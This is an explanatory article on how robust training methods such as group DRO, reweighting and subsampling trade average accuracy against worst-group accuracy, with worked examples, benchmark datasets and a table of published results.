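# The trade-off between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy in robust training

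## Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the training methods that favour each

Engineers normally train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, to make as few errors as possible on average over a set of labelled examples. This average weights each kind of input by how common it is, so a classifier can fail on a rare kind and still score very well. The robust training described here tries to improve accuracy on the kind of input the classifier handles worst, and it often lowers average accuracy. The size of the drop depends on the data, the method and which of several averages a researcher reports.

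Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. It classified every training picture correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on new ones, but reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%. The network probably relied on the background. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background alone was enough to classify most of them correctly.

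Standard training of this kind is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It remains the baseline for nearly every comparison in this field.

### Groups and the accuracies measured on them

A group is a subset of the data, usually defined by a label and an attribute. The Waterbirds dataset has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The background is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in every group.

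Let $a_g$ stand for the share of correct predictions on group $g$, $p_g$ for that group's share of the training data, and $m$ for the number of groups. Researchers then report some of the following:

- **Average accuracy** is the share of correct predictions on data with a stated mix of groups, normally the training mix.
- **Adjusted average accuracy** is $\sum_g p_g a_g$: accuracies from the test set, weighted by shares from the training set.
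- **Worst-group accuracy** is $\min_g a_g$.
- **Unbiased accuracy** is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_g a_g$, in which every group counts equally.

The adjustment matters when the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set, as it does in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, because the training proportions would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. To make the average reflect the training mix, they measured accuracy on each group separately and weighted the results by the groups' shares of the training set. Later work kept this convention, including *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), which computes its Waterbirds average in the same way. It also chooses which trained model to report by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which favours models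 that do well on the worst group.

A hypothetical classifier that looks only at the background illustrates the differences between these measures. *ExMap* (2024) gives the training counts for Waterbirds as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The classifier gets every landbird on land and every waterbird on water right, and every other bird wrong. Its adjusted average accuracy is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95.0%. Its unbiased accuracy, the unweighted mean over groups, is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Groups with many training examples dominate the weighted mean, which is why *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) reports the unweighted mean alongside the other two figures.

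### What a rare group adds to the average

Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.17%. A method that raises accuracy on them by 25 points adds 25 × 0.0117, or about 0.3 points, to the adjusted average. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the images, so losing one point there lowers the adjusted average by about 0.7 points. One point on the largest group therefore changes the adjusted average as much as 62 points on the smallest.

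So a method can raise accuracy by 25 points on the smallest group, lower it by half a point on the largest, leave the other groups unchanged, and still have a slightly lower adjusted average. Someone choosing between models by adjusted average alone would reject it.

The same arithmetic helps show where robust methods lose average accuracy. This loss is usually measured in percentage points relative to a stated ERM baseline. In Waterbirds, the smallest group can change the adjusted average by at most 1.2 points, even if accuracy on that group goes from 0% to 100%, so a loss of three or four points must come mainly from the common groups.

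### Three training objectives

ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the training data $\hat P$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives a wrong label a high probability.

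Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet in use, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; L_Q(\theta)$$

Here $L_Q(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from the distribution $Q$.

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set (Sagawa and colleagues call it the uncertainty set), and the results depend heavily on how it is chosen. A set that includes every distribution within some distance of the training data protects against many shifts, but it may include implausible distributions and produce an overly pessimistic model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents group DRO as a way to avoid this problem by naming the groups that matter and including only mixtures of them.

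Group DRO does exactly that. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, its ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g} q_g = 1\Big\}$$

This set contains infinitely many mixtures, yet the worst of them always includes one that consists of a single group. To see why, fix a model and write $L_g$ for its expected loss on group $g$. Its loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average of the group losses, and no weighted average can exceed the largest number in it. Putting all the weight on the group with the largest loss reaches that maximum. With group losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for instance, no choice of weights can give more than 0.9. (If two groups tie for worst, mixtures of those two do equally badly, but neither group alone does any better.) The objective shrinks to

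$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

and in training one replaces each $L_g$ by the average loss over the training examples of that group.

In the same notation, ERM minimises $\sum_g q_g L_g$ with each $q_g$ fixed at the training share $p_g$, which is 0.0117 for waterbirds on land. Group DRO instead shifts weight to the groups where the model's loss is currently highest. This requires a group label for every training example, but the trained model does not need one to make predictions. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) further enlarges the ambiguity set to allow for uncertainty about the distribution within each group.

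If a large network can fit every training example, its loss is close to zero on all groups at once, so a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. Under either objective, the model can still do badly on new data from the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept their networks from fitting the training data completely, either with a heavy penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. The choice of objective determines which training examples the network gets wrong only when it doesn't fit them all. ERM then tends to leave errors in the rare groups, while group DRO spreads them more evenly.

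### The group DRO algorithm

Computing every group's full loss before each update would be slow on a large dataset, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm uses a single example at each step and keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group alongside the model parameters.

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, every group having the same chance, and draw one example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of the example's loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
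3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Update the model by a gradient step scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta;(x,y))$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the sampled example has a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises to 0.25 × $e^{0.2}$, or about 0.305. Renormalisation brings it to 0.289 and lowers the other three to 0.237 each. A loss near zero would have left the weights almost unchanged. These multiplications compound over thousands of steps, so a group with persistently high loss comes to dominate the updates until the model improves on it. Another group then becomes the worst and starts to gain weight.

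An earlier version of the algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that the error of their version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental. Its running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

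They also proposed a correction for group size, because a model generalises less well from fewer examples. Before taking the maximum, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. The value that did best on the Waterbirds validation data was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land (56 examples) and 0.03 for landbirds on land (3,498 examples). At $C = 4$ the correction was too large, and the smaller groups improved at the expense of the larger ones.

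The algorithm gives more weight to groups with high loss, but high loss doesn't always mean that a group needs it. Phan and colleagues point out that a few outliers or wrong labels can raise a group's loss and keep the model from fitting the other groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes equal loss in every group as the ideal outcome, which assumes that labels are about equally noisy across groups.

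### Other ways to favour the worst group

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, or equivalently draws training examples from every group with equal probability. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which in Waterbirds would leave 224 of 4,795 images. Two-stage upweighting, the approach of *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains a first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples that the first got wrong.

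Last-layer retraining, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), refits only the final layer of an ERM network on group-balanced data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes the method as taking half of the validation set, keeping all of its smallest group, randomly cutting the other groups to the same size, and fitting a logistic regression to the features the network computes just before its last layer.

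Reweighting and group DRO both assign weights to groups, but fixed weights cannot always reproduce the group DRO solution. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that there are fixed weights under which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. For non-convex losses, they constructed a counterexample with two data points, in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. Weighting groups by inverse frequency is a rule of thumb, and it ignores that some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size.

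The methods also differ in how much of the data needs group labels. Group DRO and reweighting need them for the whole training set. Last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out part, and *Just Train Twice* needs none for training. Comparisons that ignore this difference can mislead. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists whether each method uses group labels from the training data, the validation data or both.

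### The datasets

That 2026 paper still tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so the standard benchmarks have changed little. The networks used in the early experiments, however, are now old. Five datasets recur in the literature on the trade-off.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 4: label × background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
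| CelebA hair colour | Blond or dark hair | 4: label × gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 6: label × negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not toxic | 16, overlapping: label × identity mentioned | 269,038 | Toxic comments that mention "other religions" (520 of 133,782 test comments, 0.4%) |
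| FMoW-WILDS | 62 types of building or land use | 5: region of the world | 76,863 | Oceania |

Waterbirds is synthetic. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, which let them set the strength of the correlation between bird type and background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, hair colour was already correlated with gender. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how a second sentence relates to a first. Contradictions in the dataset contain words such as "never" and "nobody" unusually often because of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences.

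The versions of CivilComments and FMoW-WILDS used here come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets built around shifts that occur in practice. CivilComments contains comments on online articles, grouped by label and by which of eight identities they mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White). The groups are split by label because two identities could otherwise show equal accuracy even if the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse directed at the other. Because a comment may mention several identities or none, the overall average is not a weighted sum of the sixteen group accuracies. A standard language model trained by ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. The smallest group has only 520 test comments, so sampling error alone is about two points at that level of accuracy,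 and small differences between methods on this dataset deserve little trust.

FMoW-WILDS consists of satellite images grouped by region only, not by label. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the main test images from 2016 onwards. On those later images, an ERM network averaged 53.0%, and its worst region was Africa at 32.3%. Africa has few training images, but that doesn't seem to explain its low score, because Oceania has even fewer and scored 59.1%, the highest of the five regions. On test images from the training years, the same network did better in Africa (69.1%) than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may differ more from that of the data-rich regions and may have changed more over the period. If so, giving a small group more weight in training can't be expected to fix the shortfall.

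## When the two goals conflict and when one model can serve both

Average and worst-group accuracy conflict when a feature that misleads in a rare group predicts the label better overall than the core features, which are the features that work in every group. In Waterbirds, the core features are those of the bird itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a core feature predicts the right label 85% of the time in every group, while a spurious attribute agrees with the label in 95% of the data. A classifier that follows the attribute is 95% accurate on average, but it gets every example wrong in the groups where the attribute and the label disagree. A classifier that follows the core feature is 85% accurate in every group and on average.

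Now let a classifier follow the core feature with probability $\lambda$ and the attribute otherwise. Its accuracy is $100 - 15\lambda$ where attribute and label agree, and $85\lambda$ where they disagree. Weighting these 95 to 5 gives

$$\text{average} = 95 - 10\lambda, \qquad \text{worst group} = 85\lambda$$

Each point gained in worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy by about 0.12 points (10/85). If both labels are equally common and the classifier's only inputs are these two yes-or-no cues, the mixtures form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls.

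If the core feature were 97% reliable, a classifier that followed it would have 97% average accuracy and 97% worst-group accuracy, and the conflict between these rules would disappear. The conflict would also disappear if the attribute agreed with the label less often in the data used to compute the average. At 70% agreement, the attribute-only classifier would average 70% and do worse than the core-feature classifier on both measures.

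One model can serve both goals on Waterbirds when the average is taken over the unweighted test images, half of which break the correlation between bird type and background. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an ERM average of 84.1%. This is probably an unweighted average, because it is far below the 97.3% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. In the same table, group DRO beats ERM both on average (88.8%) and on the worst group (78.6% against 69.1%).

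The loss of 0.12 depends on the crude assumption that the classifier can't detect when its core feature is reliable. Suppose instead that in each group the bird is clearly visible in 70% of the images, where the core feature is always right, and hidden in the other 30%, where it is right half the time. The core feature is still right 85% of the time overall, but the classifier can now use a better rule.

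| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the attribute | 95% | 0% |
| Follow either cue, at random with equal odds | 90% | 42.5% |
| Follow the core feature where it is clear, the attribute elsewhere | 98.5% | 70% |
| Follow the core feature | 85% | 85% |

Going from the first rule to the third improves both accuracies. Going from the third to the last raises worst-group accuracy by 15 points but lowers average accuracy by 13.5, a loss of 0.9 points for each point gained. So early gains in worst-group accuracy can come without any loss in average accuracy, while the last ones can require a large loss. A core feature that is 97% reliable overall would not quite remove the conflict here either. If it were clear in 94% of images, using the attribute on the remaining 6% would give an average accuracy of 99.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 94%. The conflict disappears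 completely only when the attribute adds no information about the label once the core feature is known.

Park and colleagues derive a formula that separates two ways of helping the worst group. Write $R_{\text{spu}}$ for how closely the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction in the network's internal features, multiplied by how far the groups differ along that direction, and $R_{\text{core}}$ for the same quantity in the core direction. In the usual case, where the rare groups do worst, the worst-group error is

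$$E_{\text{wg}} = \Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{spu}} - \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{core}}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the groups in which the correlation holds, the first term has a minus sign. With both quantities equal to 2, the rare groups have 50% error and the common ones 2.3%, so the average accuracy is 95.3% if common groups are 95% of the data. Setting $R_{\text{spu}}$ to zero gives 84.1% accuracy everywhere, which helps the rare groups at the expense of the common ones. Raising $R_{\text{core}}$ to 4 as well gives 97.7% everywhere. Better core features help every group, while suppressing the spurious attribute only moves errors from some groups to others.

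For regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so relying on the feature can improve predictions on data like the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. When Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were fine-tuned on sets with increasing proportions of images that break a spurious correlation, accuracy rose on such images, including kinds of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data, and fell on ordinary ones. Some of that fall may simply be due to fewer ordinary images in the fine-tuning data, because each added image replaced a randomly chosen one from ordinary benchmarks.

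### Why the difference disappears in training

The worked example concerns accuracy on new data. On its own training data, a sufficiently large network faces no such choice. Losses are never negative, so the average training loss is at least $p_g$ times the loss on any group $g$, and therefore

$$\hat L_g \le \frac{\hat L_{\text{average}}}{p_g}$$

Waterbirds on land make up 1.17% of the training set, so if the average training loss is 0.001, the average loss on that group is at most 0.086. If the average training loss is zero, the loss on every group is also zero, so the same network minimizes the ERM objective, the group DRO objective and every reweighted objective.

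Sagawa and colleagues observed this in practice. Their ERM networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. On test data, worst-group accuracy was only 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO, trained for just as long with the usual settings, did about as badly. The gap between groups came entirely from differences in generalisation to new examples.

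With strong regularisation, ERM and group DRO performed differently on the training data too. On Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

If an unregularised network classifies the rare examples correctly in training but not in testing, it has presumably memorised them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) offers evidence for this. After training has converged, the loss no longer separates examples that follow the spurious correlation from those that break it. But when Kumar applied a fixed perturbation to every training input, predictions flipped far more often for the examples that break the correlation. This fits the idea that the network classifies most examples by one shared rule and the rest by quirks of individual inputs. Rebalancing the training data with examples found this way raised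 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available.

Choosing models by average accuracy does not discourage them from relying on a spurious attribute. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), ERM models chosen this way relied almost exclusively on the spurious attribute when it was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark on a face. One of these models misclassified nearly every minority-group example in a synthetic dataset of squares.

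### When DRO amounts to rebalancing the data

For models that do leave some training loss, one can ask whether group DRO achieves anything that a suitable set of fixed weights would not. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$ and two equally common groups, whose losses are

$$L_1 = \theta^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(\theta-3)^2$$

ERM minimises the mean of the two group losses at $\theta = 2.4$, where they are 5.76 and 1.44. Group DRO minimises the larger loss at $\theta = 2$, where both are 4. Compared with ERM, group DRO lowers the worst-group loss from 5.76 to 4 but raises the average loss from 3.6 to 4.

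Fixed weights can reproduce the DRO solution here. At $\theta = 2$ the slopes of the two losses are 4 and −8, which cancel if the first group is weighted by 2/3 and the second by 1/3. Minimising the loss with those weights gives $\theta = 2$ again. Inverse-frequency weighting would instead give each group a weight of 1/2, because the groups are the same size.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that at every local minimum of a DRO problem with finitely many groups and differentiable losses, the slopes of the groups' losses cancel under some weighting. Otherwise, a small step in some direction would lower every group's loss at once, and the point could not be a minimum. The result extends to infinite ambiguity sets if a single bounded region holds nearly all the probability of every distribution in the set. Image data meets this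 condition because pixel values are bounded.

For a convex loss, any point where the weighted slope is zero is a minimum of the weighted loss, so DRO is equivalent to training on a rebalanced dataset. This is the equivalence that Sagawa and colleagues proved for convex losses. Without convexity, the point may be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with

$$L_1 = \tanh(1+w) + \varepsilon w^2, \qquad L_2 = \tanh(1-w) + \varepsilon w^2$$

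where $\varepsilon$ is tiny and positive. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both equal 0.76. Both curves bend downwards there, so the point is not a local minimum under any weighting. Minimising their equal-weight average instead sends $w$ far to one side, where one loss is close to −1 and the other close to 1. The two-point counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues makes the same point.

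It is uncertain how much this exception matters for real networks. Słowik and Bottou expect it to disappear in large networks, because studies find that their loss surfaces are mostly flat, with a few directions that curve upwards, but they say a definitive statement needs more evidence. Bad weights are a more immediate problem. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that weighting groups by inverse frequency gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group.

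Słowik and Bottou also proved a converse, which I think is the more useful half for someone deciding whether to use DRO.

 It uses a version of DRO that subtracts an allowance $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum, so that a group with a larger allowance may keep a larger loss. Any local minimum of a weighted loss is also a local minimum of this adjusted problem, if each group's allowance equals its loss at that point. ERM's own solution qualifies. In the one-parameter example, allowances of 5.76 and 1.44 make $\theta = 2.4$ a DRO solution. Choosing the allowances therefore means deciding which performance is acceptable for each group, and DRO can't make that decision. (Unequal noise is one legitimate reason for unequal allowances.)

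None of this applies once the training loss is zero, since every weighting then has the same minimisers. Słowik and Bottou suggest treating regularisation as data augmentation that replaces each training example with a set of slight variations. If the losses over these sets stay above zero, DRO and rebalancing both matter again, and in practice the two become equivalent.

### Whether larger networks sharpen the conflict

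A model can be too simple to serve both groups. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier on a population with a majority and a minority group. ERM gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, and DRO gets 83% and 82%. Słowik and Bottou recommend larger networks because a more flexible model might do well on both groups. But a larger network is also more likely to fit every training example, which removes the influence of the group weights.

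Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested what happens when a model grows well past the size at which it fits all its training data. They weighted each group by inverse frequency throughout. Average accuracy improved with size on both CelebA and Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was lower in models large enough to fit all the training data than in some smaller models. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network reached 74.4% on the worst test group, while those wide enough to fit all the training data fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. A model with 90 combinations had the best worst-group accuracy, 73.4%, and no model that fitted all the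 training data exceeded 57.6%.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require less memorisation. In the worked example, with 1,000 training examples, a network that follows the attribute has to memorise the 50 that break the correlation, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise the 150 on which that feature is wrong. A large model would therefore tend to follow the attribute. If the core feature were 97% reliable, following it would require memorising only 30 examples, and the model would tend to follow it instead.

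Simulations supported this account. One used 3,000 synthetic examples, with 90% in the majority groups and a spurious feature much less noisy than the core feature. A small model achieved the best worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 45%. When the spurious feature was pure noise, or the groups were equal in size, the largest models did best on the worst group. Increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough.

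They also proved a version of the claim for a linear model with many extra noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. The squared size of the weights it needs grows with the number of minority examples if it relies on the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. Training favours smaller weights, and therefore the spurious feature. Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while in a closely related case a model without the noise features misclassifies less than a quarter. The conditions are extreme, though, because they allow at most one example in 2,001 to belong to a minority group.

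The same analysis explains why reweighting fails. When a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly, unregularised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Giving the examples different positive weights doesn't move that boundary, but removing examples can. If the 1,000 examples above are cut to a balanced 100, the attribute misleads on 50 and the core feature misleads on only 15, so relying on the core feature now takes less memorisation than relying on the attribute. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* gives a geometric account of the same effect, in which unequal groups skew the maximum-margin boundary and equal groups restore its symmetry.

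On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, reached 74.4% and 88.7%. Subsampling reversed the effect of size, so larger networks did better on both measures. Both averages are well below the 94.8% that ERM reached in the earlier study, but the comparison is rough because that study used a larger, pretrained network, ResNet-50.

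These results concern reweighted training and don't show that small networks are safer in general. Under plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ERM more widely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varying the depth and width of several image and language networks, and found that greater size never hurt the worst group. It consistently helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. Networks trained from scratch showed no such gain, and neither did pretrained ones on CelebA, so the benefit seems to depend on what the larger network learned during pretraining. Group DRO still generally had better worst-group accuracy than ERM when group labels were available.

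A large network may also have learned usable core features but combine them badly. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) showed in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* that the bias can be confined to the final classification layer. They kept the features of an ERM network and either retrained that layer or adjusted its decision thresholds. They found that larger models with such a correction could improve both average and worst-group accuracy.

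Later work has narrowed the disagreement by separating the effects of model size and training procedure. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that larger models can harm worst-group accuracy in some cases but generally help it when combined with suitable pretraining and balanced classes. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) explain that, in theory, loss weighting is optimal when data is plentiful relative to the number of parameters but ineffective when the model can separate the training data perfectly. They study last-layer retraining as a case in between. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* instead changes the loss function itself, proposing a temperature-scaled loss that provably shifts performance between groups even in models that fit all the training data.

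*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares recent models of different sizes on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are spuriously correlated with the type of car. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where both cues agreed with the label, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. The amount of training data remained correlated with accuracy in all these groups. Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways, so these correlations can't isolate the effect of size. They do fit the earlier evidence that extra parameters help rare groups mainly when they come with better core features.

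## How much average accuracy group-robust training has cost in experiments

Group DRO has usually lowered average accuracy by one to four points relative to ERM, while raising worst-group accuracy by ten points or more. Some other methods have lowered average accuracy by ten points or more. On FMoW-WILDS, neither group DRO nor reweighting improved worst-group accuracy.

The table below combines the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues and *Just Train Twice* with results from three later papers. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) trained ERM and several robust methods three times each on four datasets. The table uses its accuracies before any adjustment of decision thresholds. *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling* (Shen and Zhao, 2025) retrained ERM and eight other methods on Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of coloured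 digits. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) proposes a method of the same name, which generates synthetic images for sparse regions of the training data and then refits the network's last layer on a balanced synthetic set.

Each pair of figures gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The average rises in two Waterbirds rows, but those rows appear to use a different average from the others, which may fully explain the rise.

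| Dataset | Robust method | Experiment | ERM | Robust model | Change in average | Change in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO, strong penalty | Sagawa and colleagues | 97.3 / 60.0 | 96.6 / 84.6 | −0.7 | +24.6 |
| Waterbirds | Two-stage upweighting | *Just Train Twice* | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | −4.0 | +14.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | Seo and Han | 97.2 / 76.3 | 95.8 / 88.0 | −1.4 | +11.7 |
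| Waterbirds | Subsampling | Seo and Han | 97.2 / 76.3 | 87.3 / 86.5 | −9.9 | +10.2 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | Shen and Zhao | 88.3 / 67.8 | 92.0 / 83.6 | +3.8 | +15.9 |
| Waterbirds | SAGE | Luo and colleagues | 90.8 / 73.2 | 93.5 / 89.5 | +2.7 | +16.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO, early stopping | Sagawa and colleagues | 94.8 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 | −3.0 | +47.2 |
| CelebA | Two-stage upweighting | *Just Train Twice* | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | −7.6 | +33.9 |
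| CelebA | Group DRO | Seo and Han | 95.5 / 34.5 | 93.2 / 88.4 | −2.3 | +53.9 |
| CelebA | SAGE | Luo and colleagues | 95.5 / 44.6 | 90.1 / 85.7 | −5.4 | +41.1 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO, early stopping | Sagawa and colleagues | 82.5 / 65.7 | 81.4 / 77.7 | −1.1 | +12.0 |
| MultiNLI | Two-stage upweighting | *Just Train Twice* | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | −3.8 | +4.7 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | Seo and Han | 92.3 / 54.5 | 90.0 / 67.7 | −2.3 | +13.2 |
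| CivilComments | Two-stage upweighting | *Just Train Twice* | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | −1.5 | +11.9 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | Shen and Zhao | 87.6 / 48.2 | 86.8 / 56.5 | −0.8 | +8.3 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Group DRO | Seo and Han | 52.6 / 34.5 | 52.0 / 33.7 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

### Group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and used the same one for group DRO. To stop the networks from fitting all the training data, they tried raising the penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They also tried training for a single epoch (one pass through the data) instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. A stronger penalty didn't improve BERT, so on MultiNLI they only stopped training early,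 after three epochs instead of 20.

On CelebA, a three-point loss in average accuracy means 82 errors per thousand images instead of 52. Blond men, the group on which ERM does worst, are only 0.85% of the training images. If the test images have the same mix, raising accuracy on blond men from 41.1% to 88.3% or more removes four or five errors per thousand images. The other three groups together must therefore have about 34 more errors per thousand images than before.

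On Waterbirds, the higher worst-group accuracy rose, the more average accuracy was lost for each further point. With the usual settings, group DRO reached 76.9% on the worst group, against 60.0% for ERM, and gained those 17 points without lowering the average, which was 97.4%. The strong penalty added 7.7 points on the worst group and took 0.8 off the average, or about 0.1 points per point gained. Adding the correction for group size raised the worst group another 5.9 points, to 90.5%, and lowered the average 2.9, to 93.7%, or about 0.5 points per point gained. In the worked example with hidden birds, the average likewise holds steady through the first gains on the worst group and falls sharply with the last ones.

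The group-size correction lowers average accuracy because it lets large groups keep a higher training loss than small ones. Group DRO pushes the corrected losses of the worst groups towards equality, so at $C = 2$ landbirds on land can keep a training loss about 0.23 higher than waterbirds on land. Some difference in training loss makes sense, since under the strong penalty alone the smallest group was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. At $C = 2$ the groups' validation accuracies were roughly equal.

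Setting $C = 4$ overcorrects, doubling the permitted difference in training loss to 0.47. Average accuracy falls because the extra errors are in common groups such as landbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy doesn't improve. On CelebA, where the penalty had already made the groups generalise about equally well, the correction raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1.

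### Giving ERM the same regularisation

The table compares group DRO with a normally trained ERM network, but the two differ in regularisation as well as objective. Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM with the strong penalty and with early stopping, so the two effects can be separated.

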